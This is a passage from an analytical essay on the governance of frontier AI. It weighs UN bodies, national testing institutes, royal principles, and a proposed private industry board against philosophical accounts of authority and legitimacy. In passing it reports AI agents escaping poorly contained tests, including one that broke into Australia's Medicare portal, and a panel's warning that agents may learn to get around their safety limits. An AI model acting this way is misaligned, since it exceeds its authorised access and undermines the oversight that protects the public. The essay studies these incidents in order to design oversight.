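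On 23 September Altman made a more modest appeal to the UN Security Council. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also said that companies shouldn't build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. Xinhua's account mentions neither certification nor American leadership, which China and Russia, both with vetoes on the Council, would have been unlikely to support.

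Both proposals are weaker than one Altman made in May 2023, when he and two colleagues wrote that the most capable AI would probably need an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. He may still hold that view, since a company can support a distant goal and ask for something easier first. But an authority with those powers could stop the dangerous cyber model, while the standards he requested at the UN could only help people agree that it was dangerous.

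Amodei suggested to the same meeting that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This seems the most achievable of the labs' ideas, because the United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and have already accepted the underlying rule. The convention has no inspectors, though, and a new ban without inspectors would have the same weakness.

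### Could a board begin without the United States or China?

A board could begin without both countries if it took on the lighter tasks first. Its members could agree on what counts as an AI incident, share their reports, write common tests and recognise each other's auditors. They could also pool their markets, as LaForge and Orr propose, by writing the same conditions into their own laws.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for a treaty on the grounds that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from AI without cooperating. In a framework convention, states accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later. States used this method to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on a convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits two years later. The protocol also restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave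 those countries a reason to join. However, the United States, which made a large share of the chemicals, supported that treaty from the start.

The signatories of the September call do control one essential supply, the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to export them for use by countries that rejected the board's rules. This would put pressure on AI labs only slowly, because they could keep using the chips they already have. It would also be risky, because the machines contain American parts and Washington could retaliate.

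The board's inspectors couldn't enter a laboratory in the United States or China without that country's consent. Companies might invite them, as some have invited AISI, but the US government could forbid it, as it kept Anthropic's models from foreigners in June.

The IAEA's early history is somewhat encouraging, because its founders began drafting without the Soviet Union, and communist China didn't join until 1984. But the United States, one of the two leading nuclear powers, had proposed the agency and was ready to supply it with uranium. A board without either of the leading AI powers could prepare rules for them to adopt after a serious accident and protect its members' markets in the meantime, but it couldn't halt research at a frontier lab.

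### The UN panel and the national institutes

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Member states agreed to create it, along with a regular meeting of governments, in their 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set out the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, with no more than two from any country or organisation. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

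The panel's job is to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. In June, according to the United Nations, it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". In September it reported on the Hugging Face attack, concluding that OpenAI had neglected basic security and that future agents might understand their safety limits well enough to get around them. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. For example, developers could restrict the tools agents use, log the agents' actions and build a way to cut them off (Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*).

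The UN panel can't demand a company's records, test a model without permission or order anyone to follow its advice. The EU's scientific panel can at least trigger a response from a regulator with the power to fine. The UN panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and other groups discuss the findings there, but the Dialogue can't make binding decisions. The Assembly excluded military AI from the remit of both the panel and the Dialogue.

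National institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have much of the practical ability to test AI models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to link these institutes in a network. The UK government announced that the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor incidents. The network began with nine countries and the EU, and China isn't a member. Members have since tested models together, including AI agents, and compared their methods.

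The network could supply an international board with tests and trained staff, but it has no authority to give it. Each institute can do only what its own government allows, and AISI depends on companies' cooperation. Resources are also uneven. CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

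| | Manchester Compact, as planned | UN scientific panel | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The G20's leaders | The UN General Assembly | The states that join |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody, until countries pass laws | Nobody | States that accept inspections, which then bind companies |
| What happens to a company that refuses? | Nothing, unless national law provides a penalty | Nothing | A penalty under national law |
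| Who can overrule it? | Each government | The General Assembly can change its mandate | Its board of 35 states |
| Who pays? | Undecided | The UN | Mainly member states |

### The king's principles and what convening can do

On 4 December King Charles III received AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where he had gathered industry leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises international discussions, published the ten principles. They state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it, the Associated Press reports. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives.

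The king has no authority over these companies. A British monarch can't make law without Parliament, and the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National. One principle gives developers and deployers "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court or regulator would have to decide what share was proportionate, and the principles don't name a body to do this.

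Still, an invitation from someone outside party politics can bring competitors together. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 showed how much a host can achieve by invitation. Every country represented, including the United States and China, signed a statement on AI's risks, as Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, emphasised in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test their models. The network of institutes grew out of the summits that followed.

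The British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, could fund and staff a testing institute, much as NIH could write Asilomar's conclusions into its grants. The Dumfries House Principles could have a comparable effect if Burnham used them to draft the Compact, or if a large customer wrote them into contracts. Otherwise, they will mostly serve as a list of promises for critics to quote when a company breaks one.

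### Do international bodies escape capture?

An international board should be harder for one industry to capture than a national regulator. If a company won over the president of the United States, it would still have to persuade governments in Berlin, Nairobi and Singapore. Many governments have no major AI company of their own to protect, and their citizens share the risks.

But powerful members can do much the same damage. A body that works by consensus can adopt only what its most reluctant member accepts, so a company that can sway the US government may not need influence anywhere else to block a measure. A government can also withhold money or leave. In 1982 the United States stopped participating in the IAEA for several months after the agency's general conference rejected Israel's credentials. The United States was the agency's largest contributor, so its threat to leave permanently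 was serious.

Large companies often like the idea of international rules. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told a British parliamentary committee in February 2026 that they would welcome more harmonised standards (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). A single standard saves companies money even if it is strict, so their support doesn't show that they want weak rules. But one standard would also give them one text to lobby over, and a small country that wanted stricter rules might face pressure to accept the common ones.

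Some people involved in international AI governance also have personal ties to AI companies. The UN panel includes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, but as one of 40 members she can't control its reports. In 2025 Sunak sought official advice on taking a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). He had left office more than a year earlier, and nothing suggests that he softened the Bletchley agreements in the hope of a job. Neither case is capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, but an international board would need rules on outside work and on the jobs its leaders take after they leave.

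Dependence on company expertise is the harder problem. The labs know their models best, and a board without its own testers would have to accept much of what the labs told it. AISI, one of the strongest public testing bodies in the world, has a budget of about $80 million a year. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture averages $200 million a year for a single company's outside evaluator.

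## Does a failing government give others the right to act?

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, and the White House has left most of the work to the companies. Some people conclude that the companies themselves, or foreign governments, are entitled to step in. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI poses a grave risk.
2. The government responsible for the companies won't act in time.
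3. Somebody else can reduce the risk.
4. So that party may found a governance board.
5. So the companies have a duty to obey it.

The second premise is a prediction, and such predictions are often wrong. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an order on testing models, then signed a similar one 12 days later. The third premise is also harder to meet than it looks, because a board that tests models well won't reduce the risk much if no one acts on its findings.

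If all three premises are true, the fourth step is fairly easy to accept, because companies need nobody's permission to test one another's models under a contract and publish the results, and a foreign regulator can already set conditions on what companies sell in its own country. The fifth step is much harder to justify.

### From permission to authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three meanings of political authority. The weakest is a liberty to rule, which means a government is justified in issuing and enforcing rules even if no one has a duty to obey them. The second is a power to create duties by giving orders. The third, a full right to rule, adds that people owe their obedience to the government itself. A grave risk that governments neglect would give a board at most the first of these. It doesn't explain why a lab that thinks the board's test is flawed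 should obey an order to wait.

Emergencies can seem to create a duty to obey. If a nurse who comes across a road accident tells bystanders to stand back, they should probably obey. They can see the danger for themselves, they lose almost nothing by obeying, and the nurse stops giving orders when the ambulance arrives. A board that delays a product for months because of a disputed test needs a better justification.

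Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. People who argue from government failure can make a similar mistake by assuming that an institution has a right to act for the same reasons.

Functionalist philosophers would defend the fifth step. They think some ends, such as peace or basic justice, are so urgent that a state may rule without its subjects' consent when those ends require coordinated action. Otherwise, a few unreasonable people could leave everyone unprotected by refusing consent. If preventing an AI catastrophe is one of those ends, a board might have authority over labs that never joined it.

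A. John Simmons replies that if one country annexed part of another and governed it well, most people would still deny that it had a right to rule there. They would presumably say the same of a European agency that took charge of laboratories in California. Simmons also points out that Amnesty International can't demand dues from people who haven't joined, however much good the money would do, because they may support human rights in some other way. Likewise, a lab might meet its duty to prevent a catastrophe through its own tests or through a different board.

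The Amnesty reply works for some safety rules but not others. Labs can protect their models from theft in several equally good ways. A joint pause, however, works only if everyone stops at the same time and on the same terms.

A principle of fairness may also bind outsiders. If four labs delay their releases under reasonable rules and a fifth uses the time to overtake them, the fifth is exploiting their restraint. Robert Nozick objected to the principle by arguing that neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker can't force a listener to take a turn just because the listener has enjoyed the broadcasts. Defenders answer that the principle holds for benefits people can't live decently without, and protection from a disaster is closer to those than to street entertainment. So the fifth lab may well owe the others a fair share of restraint, though that could be less than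 a board founded by its competitors demands.

### Raz: would the labs do better by obeying?

Joseph Raz justified authority by the service it performs. On his account, a body has authority over people if they would probably follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. Its orders then replace some of their own reasons, so they shouldn't reconsider the question each time. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz mentions limited knowledge, bias and weak resolve as grounds for letting someone else judge.

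Those grounds apply to the company that wants to release its dangerous cyber model next week. It already has a strong reason not to help criminals attack hospitals. But it believes the test exaggerates the danger, and it would be tempted to believe that even if the test were sound, because a competitor is close behind. If a competent and less biased board tells the company to wait, it should wait even though it still disagrees.

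SAFA, the board that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would be competent, but its independence is more doubtful because each founder would want a lenient precedent for its own models. A foreign regulator doesn't have this conflict of interest because it sells no models. But the EU's AI Office is short of specialists, so a leading lab may understand a technical test better than the office does.

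This kind of authority can apply to some decisions and some labs but not others. SAFA might have authority over how labs isolate dangerous tests, which OpenAI did badly in July, but not over which research they pursue. It might also have authority over a careless lab but not over one whose testers are better than SAFA's.

Raz also thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of authority, perhaps the main one. This strengthens the claim to authority of a board that can get every leading lab to wait, because no lab can achieve that by good judgement alone. It strengthens SAFA's claim less, since Meta and the Chinese labs would be outside it. On this view, a board needs some power before it can have much authority.

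The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that superior judgement doesn't entitle anyone to obedience, any more than it lets a financial adviser give a client orders. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz discusses the related complaint that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or community membership could create one. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's theory can't explain why democratic decisions have authority. Several bodies might judge AI models better than the labs do, and expertise alone doesn't settle which of them has the right to give orders. Nathan Adams proposes that a body must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for the duties it imposes. A new board could begin to show this by compensating a lab it had delayed by mistake.

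### Buchanan and Keohane: compared with what?

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard of legitimacy for global institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which have neither a world electorate nor an army. Its first main criterion is that an institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. Second, it must provide benefits that people couldn't get from a feasible alternative. Third, it must not stray seriously from its own procedures and goals. An institution can fall short on one criterion and still be legitimate, particularly if the alternatives are very bad.

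Keohane (2007), in *Governance and Legitimacy*, treats the first two criteria as essential and tentatively suggests that the standard could also apply to partnerships between governments and companies. SAFA is more private than such partnerships, but the questions still make sense.

SAFA would probably pass the first test easily. Whether it passes the second depends on the alternative. If the only alternative is the White House Accord, under which each company picks its own auditor, a shared standard for auditors is a clear improvement. SAFA's claim would weaken as soon as Congress could realistically create a public regulator. Keohane similarly judges Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe illegitimate because Mugabe's earlier rule had shown that a much better government was possible. The EU's law is some evidence that public regulation of frontier AI is possible, though not that Congress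 would pass such a law.

SAFA would fail on integrity if it promised to hold labs to their commitments and then certified auditors who overlooked broken ones. Outsiders would struggle to discover this, because an institution's staff know far more about it than anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require an institution to justify its most important decisions publicly and to let critics dispute its goals and whom it answers to. They compare an institution that withholds the information critics need with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

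It also matters whom the board answers to. The World Bank was highly accountable, they write, but to its biggest donors. SAFA would have the same defect if only its three founders could dismiss its leaders. To meet this standard, a board would have to disclose more about its inspections than INPO, the nuclear industry's board, does, though it wouldn't have to publish instructions for a cyber-attack.

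Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. SAFA lacks that consent, and the AI Office has it from the EU's members but not from the United States. The presumption has exceptions. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war couldn't make an institution meant to restrain it illegitimate merely by objecting. Buchanan and Keohane also observe that democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests and that outside institutions can help correct this. Australia could use that argument after an American company's agent broke into its Medicare portal. The argument supports a demand that OpenAI contain its tests and report escapes quickly, but it doesn't give Australia a say in all of OpenAI's research.

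### Democratic accounts: who had a say?

Democratic theories hold that people who share a society need common rules but disagree about what those rules should be, so they should decide by a procedure that gives each person an equal say. On this view, someone who defies the result claims more say than everyone else. The duty to obey comes from the equality of the procedure, so it holds even for people who think the decision was wrong.

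The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply this kind of view to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They object that most discussion of AI governance focuses on outcomes and neglects how people make the decisions. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties it would need to be legitimate.

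By that standard SAFA has no authority over the public or over companies outside it, because nobody affected by its decisions would have voted for it. It could still do technical work for an elected legislature that set its goals. A foreign regulator has a stronger claim to authority within its own borders, where voters can remove the politicians responsible for it, but those votes don't authorise it to govern Americans.

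This account seems to leave people unprotected when their own institutions fail. Whether others may then act depends partly on how the institutions failed. Anyone who imposes a rule that an elected legislature considered and rejected is overriding the voters, but a deadlocked legislature has made no decision to override. Frontier AI in the United States is a mixed case, because Congress has never voted to leave the labs unregulated, but an elected president has repeatedly chosen voluntary measures.

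Companies that agree to restrain themselves don't override an elected government, because the law lets them be more careful than it requires. They would come much closer to doing so if they used their control of chips or cloud computing to force the same restraint on everyone else.

Under all three accounts, a private board may test, publish and advise, but it would struggle to justify demanding obedience from a company that never joined. Raz's theory gives a competent board the strongest claim to authority, but only where the board judges better than the company does.

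### Private rules and the threat of law

Private rules tend to work best when companies believe the government will otherwise impose its own. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy". Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse discuss it in *Governance without a state: Can it work?* (2010).

In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but they missed the target by about 14 grams. The EU then passed a law in 2009 that required 130 grams by 2015, with fines for manufacturers that failed. The industry met that target two years early, but some of the improvement appeared only in official laboratory tests, and cars emitted considerably more on the road. Even a strong threat can encourage companies to aim for better test results rather than real improvements, and AI developers would face the same temptation.

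After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which had no penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. Poor performers could apparently join for the reputation and change little. INPO, which was backed by a federal regulator, had better results.

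People most want private rules where the state is weak, but a weak state can't supply the threat of intervention that makes those rules work. Börzel and Risse think other pressures can sometimes replace that threat, including foreign governments, markets and a community's own norms.

South Africa's experience with HIV partly supports the view that others may act when a government fails. In 2002 the mining company Anglo American began to offer its infected employees free antiretroviral drugs, while President Thabo Mbeki's government was still resisting treatment. The public programme started in 2004. But Anglo American had a selfish reason to help, because sick miners were expensive, and its programme didn't reach most of the people who needed the drugs. AI companies similarly have stronger reasons to protect their own secrets and computers than to protect other people's.

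A better model is the factory safety agreement that followed the Rana Plaza building collapse in Bangladesh. The collapse, in April 2013, killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Weeks later, foreign clothing brands and trade unions signed the five-year agreement, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. Engineers working under it inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their reports. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case. By the time a local body took over in 2020, factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

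The agreement worked in a country with weak enforcement because the factories depended on foreign customers and courts in the brands' home countries could enforce an arbitrator's award. It also came after a catastrophe. SAFA has none of these advantages yet, although the EU's power to fine developers could give SAFA's members a reason to take its standards seriously.

Forest certification is a less encouraging case. Environmental groups and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. Most of the forest it certifies is in Europe and North America, where states already protected forests fairly well, rather than in the tropics, which had worried its founders most.

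### Is the United States a weak state?

Keohane proposes relaxing democratic standards where a government can't keep order or make coherent decisions, since no feasible institution there would meet them. He would also consider whether an institution is getting better or worse, so a flawed board that can improve may deserve more support than a slightly better one that can't. In a reply to Keohane's lecture, Fritz Scharpf argues that if weak capacity justifies lower standards, the standards have to rise again as the capacity returns.

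That consequence counts against applying Keohane's argument to the United States. The federal government forced Anthropic to disable a model in the summer of 2026, so it has the power to act, but it has mostly chosen not to. A private board in the United States should therefore meet something close to ordinary democratic standards before anyone treats its orders as binding. A government with no labs, few experts and little bargaining power has a much better claim to the lower standard, as does a board acting on its behalf.

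The government's ability to disable a model in days also makes the threat of law more credible than it looks. It could do so again after an accident or an election. That may be enough to make the labs take SAFA seriously, but because the threat is unpredictable, they have little idea which standards would satisfy the government.

### Three objections

Critics say that companies help cause the government weakness they then cite to justify acting themselves. Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs lobbied against a federally supervised board, would have little credibility if they later founded a private one on the grounds that Washington had failed to act. The charge fits SAFA's founders less well because they had been open to federal oversight, though people at OpenAI have funded opponents of strict regulation. A company's lobbying is a good reason to keep it from controlling a board, but it doesn't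 justify having no board at all, because the public needs protection from a dangerous model whoever is to blame for the missing law.

The second objection, that private rules forestall law, has experimental support. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told American voters, activists and officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. SAFA needs more members to be effective, but gaining them might discourage legislation further. The American electricity industry's council eventually asked Congress to make its standards compulsory, and SAFA's founders could put the same request in its charter.

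The third objection is that anyone can call a government captured. A lab that disliked a new safety law could claim that its rivals had bought the law and say it would follow a friendlier private board instead. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would expose some false claims, but someone other than the lab should apply it.

Much of the danger would go away if a complaint that the government does too little could justify only rules stricter than the law, never an exemption from it. A false accusation of capture would then cause some delay and expense, but it wouldn't release anyone from a public duty. It could still do harm, for example by holding back a useful medical model, so the board would also need limits on how long it can exist and on its leaders.

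### Safeguards for a provisional board

An expiry date would force the founders to justify the board again. Italy's constitution applies a strict version of this rule to urgent government decrees, which have the force of law but lapse unless parliament approves them within 60 days. For years Italian governments reissued decrees that had lapsed, until the Constitutional Court stopped the practice in 1996. An AI board's charter would need a similar ban on restarting the same board under another name.

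Approval by a legislature would fix the main flaw in how a private board was created. The charter could make the board's strongest powers, such as a veto over releases, expire after perhaps two years unless a legislature has approved the board. Silence from Congress shouldn't count as approval. The board's testing and incident reporting could continue either way, because ending them wouldn't benefit the public.

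Companies can also control a board by funding it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, used to depend partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accountants. In 1994 it abandoned a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, after fierce opposition from business and the Senate. Congress gave it a compulsory fee from listed companies in 2002, and it adopted the rule in 2004. But the collapse of Enron had changed the politics by then, so the fee may not be why the rule succeeded. SAFA can't levy a compulsory fee, but its founders could pay several years' budget into an irrevocable trust.

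The evidence on moves between regulators and industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill to future employers. Because so few people are qualified, banning all such moves would leave an AI board short of staff. A better rule would make evaluators wait a year or two before joining any company whose models they had judged.

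One or two public seats on an AI board are probably not enough. North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer member when it tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by the people it regulates has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. In Bangladesh, unions held as many seats as brands on the committee that ran the factory safety agreement. An AI board could give half its votes to people with no financial interest in a lab, including some from hospitals, utilities and other likely victims of an attack.

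Published dissent helps outsiders notice when a board has ignored its own experts. In November 2020 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted on whether the main trial of an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, showed that it worked. Ten voted no and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June. Because the votes were public, doctors and insurers knew how weak the support was. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, severely restricted payment for the drug, and its maker later abandoned it. Publishing the votes didn't stop the approval, but it limited the damage. If SAFA cleared the dangerous cyber model over its own testers' objections, a published dissent would at least warn customers before they installed it.

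### Whom does the public trust?

Neither the American government nor AI companies can count on public trust, and the gap between them is too small to give either much of a mandate. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

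People can distrust the government and still want AI to be regulated. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. That is encouraging for an independent board, but a board that three labs founded and paid for would have to persuade people that its experts were independent.

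In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust can be mistaken, and these figures don't show that anyone has a right to rule. But they suggest that an American board, public or private, would win cooperation abroad more easily if Europeans helped to run it.
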